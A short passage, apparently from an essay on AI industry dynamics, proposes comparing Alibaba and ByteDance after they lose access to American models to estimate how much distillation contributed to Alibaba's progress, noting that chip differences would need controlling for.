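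Researchers could compare individual companies instead, much as Furman and colleagues compared stem cells with RNA interference. If Alibaba slows sharply after losing access to American models but ByteDance, which reportedly bans distillation, does not, then distillation probably explained much of Alibaba's earlier progress. The researchers would have to allow for differences in the two companies' chips.
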